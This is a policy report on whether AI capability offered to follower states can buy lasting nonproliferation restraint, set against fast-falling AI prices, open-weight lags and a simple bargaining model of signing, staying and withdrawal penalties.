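# Offering depreciating AI capability in exchange for lasting restraint

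## What is offered, what is asked, and why they do not last equally long

In a nonproliferation bargain, states that lack a dangerous technology promise not to acquire it, and states that already have it help them with its harmless uses in exchange. The usual model is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose official text is published by UNODA, the disarmament office of the United Nations. States without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them, and they accept inspection of their civilian nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty's first term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members decided to continue it indefinitely.

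Several researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a pact, loosely modelled on the nuclear treaty, in which the United States and its allies would share AI's benefits with states that accept safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines technology transfer, the redistribution of economic gains and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the most restraint of the three. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task. The draft suggests that other countries might join for benefits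 such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions in reserve.

Governments have not gone nearly that far. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 22 political leaders asked for mandatory safety testing, common standards and perhaps a new institution under the UN. They also asked that countries in different regions get access to scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate AI, so that the gap in who benefits does not widen. The United States and China, which have the most to offer in any bargain, did not sign.

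An inducement is a benefit that one state offers another in exchange for restraint. The restraint is a limit the recipient accepts on what it does, such as not developing AI above an agreed level. The leader is the state that has the AI capability and offers a share of it, and the follower is the state that lacks it and must decide whether to accept the restraint.

### What a leader could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possible benefits by whether they arise in the inputs to AI, the finished systems, or the money those systems earn.

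The inputs are development resources, including computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. States could pool computing power and grant time on it, much as European governments pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or a leader could subsidise a follower's use of cloud computing. The two main ways of providing computing power differ in how reversible they are, which matters in bargaining. A leader can scale back or withdraw cloud access at any time, but chips it has shipped abroad stay there. Dennis and colleagues also warn that any one input is worth little alone, since a country gains little from a large stock of chips if it has no engineers.

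The second possibility is access to finished systems. People can use an AI model through an application such as a chatbot, programmers can connect their own software to it through an interface (an API), or they can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run. A leader could subsidise the first two routes, and companies could charge less in poorer countries, as sellers of streaming and office software already do. Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that had tried such regional pricing by early 2025. Public money was also scarce. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI technology, too little to buy much restraint.

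The offer could also include a share of the financial proceeds. AI companies could pledge part of any enormous future profits, governments could tax those profits and raise their foreign aid, or an international fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Money has the advantage that the recipient can spend it on whatever it needs, including things unrelated to AI.

Money has another advantage, which matters more here. The follower can spend a given sum on whatever system is best that year, whereas a right to use one particular model ties the follower to that model as it ages. It is therefore useful to distinguish a fixed capability, meaning a given level of performance, from the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given date. A leader that promises a fixed capability is offering something that others are making cheaper. Promising the frontier would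 oblige it to keep handing over its newest and most sensitive products, year after year.

### Why sharing might draw states into an agreement

Dennis and colleagues begin from a collective action problem. All states may be safer if everyone follows common rules for dangerous AI, yet each may do better by ignoring them while the others comply. A state that is behind in AI also worries that joining will stunt its own industry before it gets going. If access to AI's benefits depends on taking part, states have more reason to join. They compare this arrangement with "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers, and write that "Grand Bargain"-style deals have succeeded in other fields. O'Keefe is more guarded about the record of such programmes, noting that some people in poorer countries understandably feel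 they fell short of their aims.

They also suggest that sharing could calm a race. If a follower believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will take nearly everything, it has reason to run a hurried, risky programme of its own, even with poor odds. A guaranteed share of the winner's gains makes losing less bad, so the follower has less reason to gamble. Dennis and colleagues add that the promise has to be credible, and warn that sharing technology rather than its proceeds can narrow the gap between the two sides and encourage a follower to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

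Both arguments depend on the follower getting something from the agreement that it could not get otherwise. For how long would that be true?

### The mismatch

The restraint has no end date, or a very distant one. Members of the nuclear nonproliferation treaty made theirs indefinite. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the problem of controlling such systems is solved, which they put at "potentially decades". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives an example of a fixed term, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits for 15 years, with a five-year extension to be settled later. But both of those states had the weapons, and each was limiting the other. A follower in a nonproliferation bargain mostly gets benefits in return, and in this bargain those benefits run out.

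Offers of AI capability lose their value because the capability does not stay exclusive. After one company reaches it, rivals match it, prices drop, and eventually someone publishes an open-weight model that does the same job. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its free or cheap availability. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated something related, which is how long other developers would need to catch up by building their own systems. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough judgements about matching the best systems of that date, and getting an older capability at current prices should be easier.

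Access to today's AI models becomes less valuable to the recipient over time, whatever either side does. A follower that accepts a permanent limit in exchange for that access will still be bound by the limit long after anyone can download equivalent models.

However, the agreement itself may affect the lag. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict very large training runs and also research into better training methods, which are one of the things that make a fixed capability cheaper. A halt that covered everyone might therefore slow the decay of the benefit offered in exchange for it. A pact between a few states would slow it much less, since developers outside the pact would go on cutting costs.

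### "May be redundant"

Dennis and colleagues themselves raise this difficulty as the first of five challenges, writing that benefit sharing "may be redundant" if AI's benefits spread widely and quickly through the market. They cite falling prices for leading models and hundreds of millions of downloads of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, in more than 150 countries. They write that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier.

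They contrast this with cost figures from around the start of 2025. Moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then an advanced model, cost about $18 a month for a million tokens in and a million out (a token is a word or part of one). That was a small fraction of a typical American's monthly income, but about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income.

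In early 2025, a leader that covered the bill would therefore have relieved an Ethiopian user of a serious expense. But the value of that offer depends on the price. If the same use had become ten times cheaper while incomes stayed the same, the shares would have dropped to roughly 0.9% in India and 1.7% in Ethiopia, and the offer would have been worth a tenth as much. These figures are also for a single user. A health ministry that wants to run a model in every clinic in the country faces a far larger bill, and Dennis and colleagues point out that costs add up at scale.

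They object, as a matter of development policy, to running a programme to deliver what the market will deliver anyway. A redundant aid programme wastes some money. The consequence is harsher in a nonproliferation bargain, because the benefit was given in exchange for a promise. If the benefit becomes redundant, the follower is left keeping the promise but no longer receives anything for it.

Redundancy may well be incomplete. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of the population was online in 2023, so even a free model may be out of reach for people without a connection or steady power. Prices could also stop falling if rising training costs left only a few sellers. The leader also has some control over what a follower can get elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in technology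 that would otherwise have spread on its own, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. That would make the inducement valuable again, at least for a while. They classify this as coercion, and a follower presumably would too.

### Four ideas from bargaining

A state's outside option is what it can get without the agreement, by building, buying or waiting. A commuter who rents a parking space may pay a high price this year. But if she knows the council will open a free car park next spring, she will not sign a lifetime lease at anything near that price. Her outside option is poor now but will soon be excellent, and the follower's position looks much the same.

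A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Suppose a teenager asks his neighbour in June to pay for a whole summer of lawn-mowing. He sincerely promises to mow until September, but the neighbour expects that by July he will have spent the money and would rather go swimming. The neighbour declines, so both are worse off. A court or a parent can sometimes enforce such a promise, but no authority above states can reliably make them keep theirs.

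They can get round this with a self-enforcing agreement, one that each side prefers to keep at every date without an outside enforcer. Two neighbours who take turns driving to work don't need a contract, because whoever skips her turn loses her lift the next day. The arrangement lasts as long as both want the lift, and ends when one of them starts working from home. Requiring both sides to prefer the agreement at every date is demanding, because an agreement that is excellent on average over thirty years can still collapse in year six if one party would then do better outside it.

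Comparing benefits across years requires a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a state values later benefits less than present ones. Someone who values £100 today and £110 in a year equally has a discount rate of 10%. At a rate *r*, a benefit *V* received *t* years from now is worth *V*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, so at 10%, £100 due in twenty years is worth about £15 now. A government with a high discount rate may therefore value an early gift highly and give little weight to a limit that will only start to harm it in two decades.

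### Signing, staying and paying

Whether a state will sign depends on how the whole package compares with its outside option on the first day. A depreciating capability can be enough to persuade it, because the capability is worth most at the start. The offer is more attractive if the state is impatient or has real doubt about when the capability will become cheap. The follower's outside option is to wait, and by waiting it loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime.

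A state could sign the agreement sincerely and still be right, by its own standards, to leave a few years later. By then it has already received the early benefits, so it compares what the agreement will still bring with what leaving would bring. Leaving may not be difficult. A party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

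The remaining doubt is whether the leader will keep providing what it promised. Dennis and colleagues expect followers to be sceptical, citing foreign aid as a precedent. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that. They add that a leader which reneges can leave a recipient worse off than if it had never relied on the help. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, an opinion piece by Accascina (2026), gives a more direct example. In mid-2026 an American export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the US Department of Commerce authorised its release to roughly a hundred institutions, all American. The US broke no benefit-sharing treaty, since none covered that model, but a government weighing a permanent promise in return for access to American models would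 have seen how quickly the access can stop.

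## How fast AI capability gets cheaper, and what keeps its value

Even if a leader never withdrew access, what it delivered would be worth less each year. AI capability is worth no more to a follower than it would cost to get elsewhere, so market prices are a fair guide to how fast the offer loses value. Such an offer is a wasting inducement, meaning one that loses value whatever either side does. How fast it loses value depends on what the leader has offered. The right to use a particular model loses value much faster than a warehouse of chips does, and a place at the frontier may not lose value at all.

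### The price of using a model

Published estimates of how fast prices fall run from about 40% a year to several hundredfold a year. They differ so widely because the researchers counted different things.

The steepest figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Its staff took the score a well-known model had reached on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched it over time. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 answered 33% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, answered 53% of them correctly at $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold each year.

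Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The median was 50-fold, or 200-fold on data since January 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest drops are also the most recent, so they may not persist. In one of the slower declines, the price of matching GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge test fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 less than three years later, or roughly tenfold a year.

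Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2025) estimated a much lower figure in *The Price of Progress*, 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated the total cost of running a benchmark by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used. Recent reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so they can be expensive to run even when the price per token is low. If the price per token falls tenfold but the newer model needs three times as many tokens, the task becomes only about 3.3 times cheaper.

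The two studies also cover different periods. Epoch AI's finding covers April 2023 to March 2025, while Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and so missed the earliest, possibly most volatile, phase of the market. Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Their central estimate was that prices fell 5.3-fold a year for the science questions and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. For software engineering the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the 90% confidence interval was wide enough to include a price rise.

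How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of capability. On the science questions, the price of scoring in the highest band that Gundlach and colleagues examined fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. This is a problem for a leader, because the impressive recent capabilities it would most naturally offer are the ones that get cheaper fastest.

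Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, constructed a measure closer to a consumer price index. It uses 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate what a model of constant capability would have cost each month. Statisticians call this a hedonic index and also use it for computers, which improve every year. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave estimates from 29% to 59%. Most of the fall came in jumps when new models arrived, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

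Much of the difference between these results and the others comes from which models they track. Epoch AI and Gundlach's group track the cheapest model that will do the job, whereas Zhu tracks the whole market, including sellers that a careful buyer would avoid. The cheapest adequate model is the right comparison for a nonproliferation bargain, because a follower needs only one adequate seller. However, Zhu notes that even the cheapest models in the new data got cheaper more slowly than earlier studies had found, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, and price declines may really have slowed.

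Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is what users care about, but could not establish any decline because the confidence intervals all include zero. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which the study had to apply to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whose work Zhu discusses, estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to test that estimate. Zhu's result is therefore not evidence that tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

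Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed patterns consistent with test questions having leaked into the models' training data. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three statistical treatments it removed roughly half or more of the measured price decline. If cheap models have partly memorised the tests, a model that matches GPT-4's score may not be as useful in a health ministry. The old capability would then have kept more of its value than any of these series suggests.

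For the Ethiopian user in early 2025, moderate use of an advanced model cost 17% of monthly GDP per head. If prices fall fivefold a year and incomes stay the same, that share drops to 3.4% after one year and 0.7% after two. If prices fall by 40% a year, it is still about 6% after two years. A leader's offer to pay this bill for a follower would lose 95% of its value in just under two years at the faster rate and in about six years at the slower one, both short periods compared with the permanent promise the follower gives in return.

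A 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year seems the best working estimate for a capability that a follower could buy off the shelf, because it accounts for the number of tokens used and assumes a sensible buyer. Prices were flat in early 2026, which is a good reason not to project this rate very far ahead.

### The cost of building one

A follower can also train its own model, at a cost that depends on somewhat different factors. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices by looking only at open-weight models, which any company may host, so nobody can charge much more than the hardware costs. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year, and the researchers attributed the remaining fall, around 3-fold a year, to better methods. The leader could slow the part of the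 price decline that comes from competition, for instance by limiting who may sell, but it has far less control over methods that engineers everywhere already know.

That estimate is for the computation needed to run a model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rate for training. Across models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a model to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is a little under 3-fold a year. Scher, writing alone in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), compared recent models with the same overall benchmark score and estimated a far higher rate, 60-fold a year, though he presents this as a quick analysis.

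These two numbers describe different situations. The lower one covers the basic skill of predicting text, over a decade when there was usually no better model to learn from. The higher one covers matching scores that somebody else has already reached, and it includes everything developers do after the initial training. They may, for example, copy a stronger model by training on its outputs. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter this.

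Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If better methods cut the cost 3-fold a year, the same capability would cost about $3.7 million to train after three years. Chips are improving too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. Both effects together would bring the cost down to around $1.1 million. At Scher's rate of 60-fold a year, better methods alone would bring it below $500, which is not plausible. That rate better describes a burst of catching up, and it would be reckless to use it as a forecast for a treaty lasting decades.

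Even the $1.1 million figure is less than a follower would spend, because it leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. But those costs are a much bigger obstacle for a small company than for a state.

### How long a lead lasts

Most followers would not need to train anything, because they could use a model that another developer had published. Their lag therefore depends on the fastest developer willing to publish its model. Epoch AI recently estimated that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, using data since January 2026. An earlier Epoch study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, put them about a year behind in 2024. Lags as short as four months are not entirely new, since DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight Chinese model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

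The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a gap of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks but warned against generalising to other tasks. A follower may want AI for drug discovery or for running a power grid, and there is no particular reason to expect the same gap there. Public benchmarks also give developers a visible target, so open-weight models may catch up sooner on benchmarks than in work that no benchmark covers.

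An open-weight model is free to download, but running it still means paying for chips and electricity. Even with those costs, open-weight models give followers a good alternative to a leader's offer. When Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy with cost as of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value across most of the cheap and middle range, and closed models led mainly at the very top. A leader therefore has very little to offer a follower that would be satisfied with the middle of the range.

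### What gets dearer

The cost of a fixed capability has fallen, but the cost of using the best model available at the time has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on their benchmarks. Tokens were getting cheaper, but the newest models used so much more computation that the total went up. In the researchers' example, if computation gets ten times cheaper and a 1% improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more. On the science questions, higher spending accompanied roughly half of the progress they measured.

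Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in price lists. The price of a token halves every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship prices show almost no downward trend, because reasoning models have cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Du sorted models by their place in the market, so the flagship trend describes the top models of each year rather than a fixed level of ability.

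Frontier access looks like a promising thing for a leader to offer followers that have difficult uses for it. Gundlach's group worries that the best systems may become available mainly to users with large budgets. If so, a follower without a deal will find frontier capability harder to get, even as weaker capability becomes easier to get. But a ministry that wants to translate tax forms gains nothing from a model that is slightly better at physics and costs ten times as much to run. Providing frontier access also costs the leader more every year.

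Chips lose value more slowly than model prices fall. At the rate Epoch AI reports, a chip's replacement value halves about every 1.7 years, as chips with the same performance get cheaper. But chips fall behind the frontier much faster than that. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, a cluster that could handle a record run today could handle only one twenty-fifth of the record in two years. The owner may not feel poorer, since the same chips will by then be running better models.

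Large clusters are also slow to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to construct. The cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. The largest known site has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and draws on the order of a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes. A better algorithm can suddenly make a model cheap, but it doesn't speed up the construction of power stations or transmission lines. Electricity supply is also attractive as an inducement because the recipient can use it for other things if AI disappoints.

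### Cheaper for everyone, and still behind

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread quickly without the countries that receive it getting any closer to the leaders. It separates two effects of progress in hardware and methods. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with a given performance. The performance effect is that each actor can get a better model from the computing power it has, and those with the most computing power tend to reach new capabilities first.

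If a leader has a hundred times the follower's computing power, and better methods reduce the computation needed for any given result 3-fold a year, the access effect brings a result that needs the leader's entire stock today within the follower's reach in a little over four years, with no additional chips. But by then the leader can also do a hundred times as much with its own stock, so it is still ahead by the same ratio. If the leader has also been buying chips, as leaders do, the ratio has grown.

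The example assumes that the follower has to train its own model. With open-weight releases, it would get the old capability within months. The gap at the top would be much shorter in time, but it would not close, because the follower can only download what others already have.

Whether falling behind the frontier matters to a follower depends on what it wants AI for. A clinic that uses a model to read X-rays gets the same benefit however good the models abroad become, and its readings may eventually be about as accurate as they can be. The fixed capability it needs will soon be nearly free. For a cyber-defence agency, a model's value depends on how good the attackers' models are, so last year's defence may be worth little. The same is true for an army or a company competing in world markets. The agency and the army want a position at the frontier, which stays scarce however far prices fall.

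Matan Chorev, who directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a large American research organisation, expects that scarcity to increase. In the Homeland Security News Wire interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he forecasts that the gap between emerging powers and the great powers will grow. None of the emerging powers has the necessary combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy. His forecast is a judgement, but it fits rising training costs better than falling model prices.

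So relative position is an inducement that lasts. But while a leader can share a translation model with a hundred countries and lose nothing, it would lose its lead by bringing them level with itself.

### When the restraint gets cheaper to break

Falling costs also make it easier each year for a follower to develop AI above the level it promised not to exceed. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a framework from RAND, examines how this affects a regime that tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors.

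Sytsma starts with a single actor, who compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so the cost falls and more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The regime will tolerate access for only some of them, and the gap between those who want the capability and those it will tolerate keeps widening. Closing that gap takes enforcement, which may eventually require more than the regime can sustain.

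A hypothetical example shows how abruptly this could happen. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to acquire this year and the cost falls fivefold annually. Two actors value it at more than $1 billion, five more at between $200 million and $1 billion, and another twenty at between $40 million and $200 million. Two actors would therefore find it worth acquiring this year, seven next year and 27 the year after. If the regime tolerates two of them and spends $10 million a year restraining each of the others, its annual spending rises from nothing to $50 million and then to $250 million. A regime with $100 million a year for enforcement would look sound for two years and fail in the third, without any change in policy.

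Export controls and rules on cloud access help by making AI capability more expensive to acquire, but in Sytsma's account they help only for a limited time. If costs fall fivefold a year, a control that doubles the price delays each new actor by about five months. If costs fall threefold, the delay is nearly eight months. The control deters actors who were only just willing to pay the original price, but not an actor that values the capability at ten times that price.

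According to Sytsma, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Controls slow the fall in cost, as described above. The window would extend further if enforcement costs grew slowly as the number of actors rose. In the example, a regime that could monitor 25 actors for little more than the cost of monitoring five would survive the third year. Sytsma also recommends using the time to build defences around the specific inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, which may stay scarce after the models have become common. Even if a model that can give advice on pathogens ends up on every laptop, its users will still need materials and a laboratory.

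The framework concerns enforcement, and an inducement reduces the need for it because a state that is content with its bargain needs less monitoring. But the progress that makes the offered model cheaper to obtain elsewhere also makes the forbidden one cheaper to build. A follower therefore gets less for its restraint just as breaking the agreement becomes less expensive, and a leader that relied on the inducement would have to replace it with enforcement as enforcement becomes more expensive.

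A leader might hope to keep users by making its supervised service cheaper than the alternatives. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot, and examines when changing their relative costs steers users as intended, when it achieves little and when it makes proliferation worse. For a fixed capability, the leader's ability to attract users on price seems likely to shrink as the alternatives get cheaper. A free supervised service saves users real money when the unsupervised alternative costs $18 a month, but if the alternative costs a few cents, they will choose on other grounds, such as privacy or freedom from being cut off.

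The measured rates vary with what the leader offers. For several of the longer-lasting goods, the available evidence is a cost trend or a construction time, not a direct estimate of value.

| What a leader could offer | How it changes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model at fixed capability, per token | 9- to 900-fold cheaper a year; median 50-fold | Epoch AI |
| Use of a model at fixed capability, whole benchmark | 5- to 10-fold cheaper a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
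| Models across the market at constant capability, per token | About 40% cheaper a year; no fall from January to July 2026 | Zhu |
| Completed tasks | About 13-fold cheaper a year; no decline established in later, thinner data | Emberson and Roodman; Zhu |
| Methods for training to a fixed capability | Computation needed falls about 3-fold a year; up to 60-fold when catching up | Ho and colleagues; Scher |
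| Early access to a new capability | Open-weight equivalent after about 4 months; 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks | Epoch AI; AISI |
| Chips | Replacement value halves about every 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Use of the best model available | 3- to 18-fold dearer a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training at the frontier | 3.5-fold dearer a year | Epoch AI |
| Gigawatt-scale data centres | About 2 years to build; no rate of decline | Epoch AI |
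| Position relative to rivals | No measured rate; Chorev expects the gap to grow | Homeland Security News Wire |

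## When a shrinking benefit can support a lasting promise

A shrinking benefit can still outweigh the burden of a permanent promise if it is large enough at the start. How large it must be depends on how much a government gives up by restraining itself and how much weight it gives to later years. A small model, devised for this report with invented values for the benefits and burdens, can illustrate this.

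Let *b* be what a follower gains each year from belonging to the agreement rather than taking its outside option. This gain shrinks at rate *d*. Let *r* be the yearly cost of the restraint, assumed constant for now, and let *i* be the discount rate, set at 5%.

### Signing for ever

A government that can never leave has to weigh the whole future on the day it signs. Paying *r* every year for ever is equivalent to paying *r*/*i* once, today. At 5% that is 20*r*, just as a fund of £20 earning 5% pays out £1 a year indefinitely. The benefit is worth *b*/(*i* + *d*) today, because it loses value through its own decline as well as through discounting. The government signs if the benefit is worth at least as much as the restraint costs, which means that at the start

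*b*/*r* ≥ 1 + *d*/*i*

If the benefit never declined, it would only have to match the cost of the restraint. If it halves each year, *d* is 0.69, and it has to start at about 15 times the cost. If it falls 50-fold each year, *d* is 3.91, and it has to start at about 79 times the cost. (The decline runs continuously, so *d* is the natural logarithm of 2 or of 50.)

The multiples are this high because a shrinking benefit adds up to so little. Over all time, a benefit that halves each year is worth about 16 months at its starting level, and one that falls 50-fold each year is worth three months, while the burden of the restraint adds up to the equivalent of twenty years.

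An impatient government is easier to persuade. At a discount rate of 20%, the required multiples drop to about 4.5 and 21, because costs in the distant future count for little. But its successors will bear those costs and decide whether to continue the restraint.

### Staying

A follower government that is free to leave only has to compare this year's benefit with this year's cost. It stays until the benefit has fallen from its starting value *b* to the cost *r*, which takes ln(*b*/*r*)/*d* years, where *d* is the benefit's continuous annual rate of decline and ln is the natural logarithm. A benefit that starts at 20 times the cost keeps the follower in for about 4.3 years if it halves each year, and for about nine months if it falls 50-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices for a fixed capability have fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. If the benefit fell at that rate, the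 follower would stay for about 1.3 to 1.9 years.

| Yearly decline in the benefit | Starting benefit needed to sign for ever | Stay of a follower free to leave, starting at 20 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 times the cost | 5.9 years |
| Halves | 15 times | 4.3 years |
| Fivefold | 33 times | 1.9 years |
| Tenfold | 47 times | 1.3 years |
| 50-fold | 79 times | 9 months |

If the benefit starts at 20 times the cost of restraint and halves each year, a follower would agree to permanent restraint, since a starting benefit of 15 times the cost would be enough. After 4.3 years, though, the remaining benefits would be worth the cost of about 16 months of restraint, while the remaining restraint would cost the equivalent of twenty years.

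A larger initial benefit only briefly delays the follower's exit. Doubling it keeps the follower in the agreement for one more year if the benefit halves annually, and for about two more months if it falls 50-fold annually. To keep a follower in for thirty years with a benefit that halves annually, the leader would have to start with a benefit worth about a billion times what the follower gives up each year through restraint.

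### Making it expensive to leave

Suppose a follower that leaves incurs a one-off penalty *P*, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of equipment. Staying another year delays the penalty, and that delay is worth *iP*. The follower therefore stays as long as *b* + *iP* is at least *r*. At a discount rate of 5%, a penalty of twenty times *r* keeps the follower from leaving even after the benefit has disappeared.

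A smaller penalty delays the follower's exit surprisingly little. One worth ten years of restraint keeps the follower in until *b* has fallen to half of *r*, which adds just one year if the benefit halves annually. A penalty large enough to rule out leaving also makes the agreement harder to join, because the follower has to treat its promise as permanent from the first day and will ask for 15 or 79 times the cost before it signs.

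A great power may face only a small penalty for breaking its promise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and concludes that they would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. The value of a good reputation would depend on whether states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which the paper calls uncertain. It would be optimistic to expect concern for reputation to sustain twenty years of restraint.

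Treaties often require notice of withdrawal, but notice is a poor substitute for a penalty, because a follower that can see its benefit shrinking will give notice early. The same paper recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories have time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve. Under the twelve-month rule, a follower in the halving case would give notice after 3.3 years and leave after 4.3, when it would have left anyway. In the 50-fold case, it would give notice on the day it joined and stay for twelve months, only three more than it wanted.

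### Why prices are only a rough guide

The model depends on how fast *b* falls, and nobody has measured that. Using price as a stand-in can overstate the decline, because people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper. If the price falls tenfold and a ministry uses five times as much, its bill only halves, and so does the value of a leader's offer to cover that bill.

If nobody will sell the capability to the follower at any price, the follower saves no money by getting it through the deal. The benefit then stays high until someone releases an equivalent, when it disappears almost at once. The benefit can also disappear while the promised model still sells for a substantial price, if a better model has become free.

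Membership may bring benefits unrelated to AI access. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two sides that can either keep to an agreement or race each other and risk a catastrophe that would harm both. The more the agreement reduces that risk, the more security a side loses by abandoning it. Falling AI prices would not erode this security benefit. If it were worth at least *r* a year, the follower would stay indefinitely with no other payment.

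That reasoning applies better to the United States and China than to a small follower, because the race would probably resume if either power left. A country whose departure changed nothing could leave and still enjoy the safer world the others had created, so its own *b* would include little of this benefit.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a leader offers a follower a new capability in exchange for lasting restraint. The capability will be free to download in four months, the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models. The follower gains 100 a year from using it and loses 5 a year from the restraint, so the offer looks generous on yearly figures.

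But the follower will get the capability whether or not it signs, so the offer is worth only four months of early use, or about 33. Under the restraint, the follower would give up 5 a year forever, which is worth 100 today at a 5% discount rate, so it should wait.

A longer lag would improve the offer, though perhaps not by enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test of spatial reasoning, in which models interpret photographs of furniture assembly. With lags of that length, early use would be worth 50 to 58. The lag would have to be about a year for early use to make up for what the follower loses through restraint. Early use worth 33 could still offset roughly eight years of restraint, if something other than the benefit kept the follower in the agreement after the first four months.

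Even 33 is a high estimate, because it assumes the follower can use the new model fully at once. A ministry that needed three months to set up the model would be only one month ahead of those that waited, and would gain about 8. Renewing the offer with each new model would be a different proposal, because the follower would get early use each time.

### If restraint gets cheaper too

In the model so far, what members lose through restraint stays constant over time, which may be too pessimistic. If an agreement forbids only dangerous frontier development, its members can use cheap AI for nearly everything else. As that AI improves, they may lose less by not building the most powerful systems. The same progress that makes the offered capability less valuable would then also reduce how much members need to be offered.

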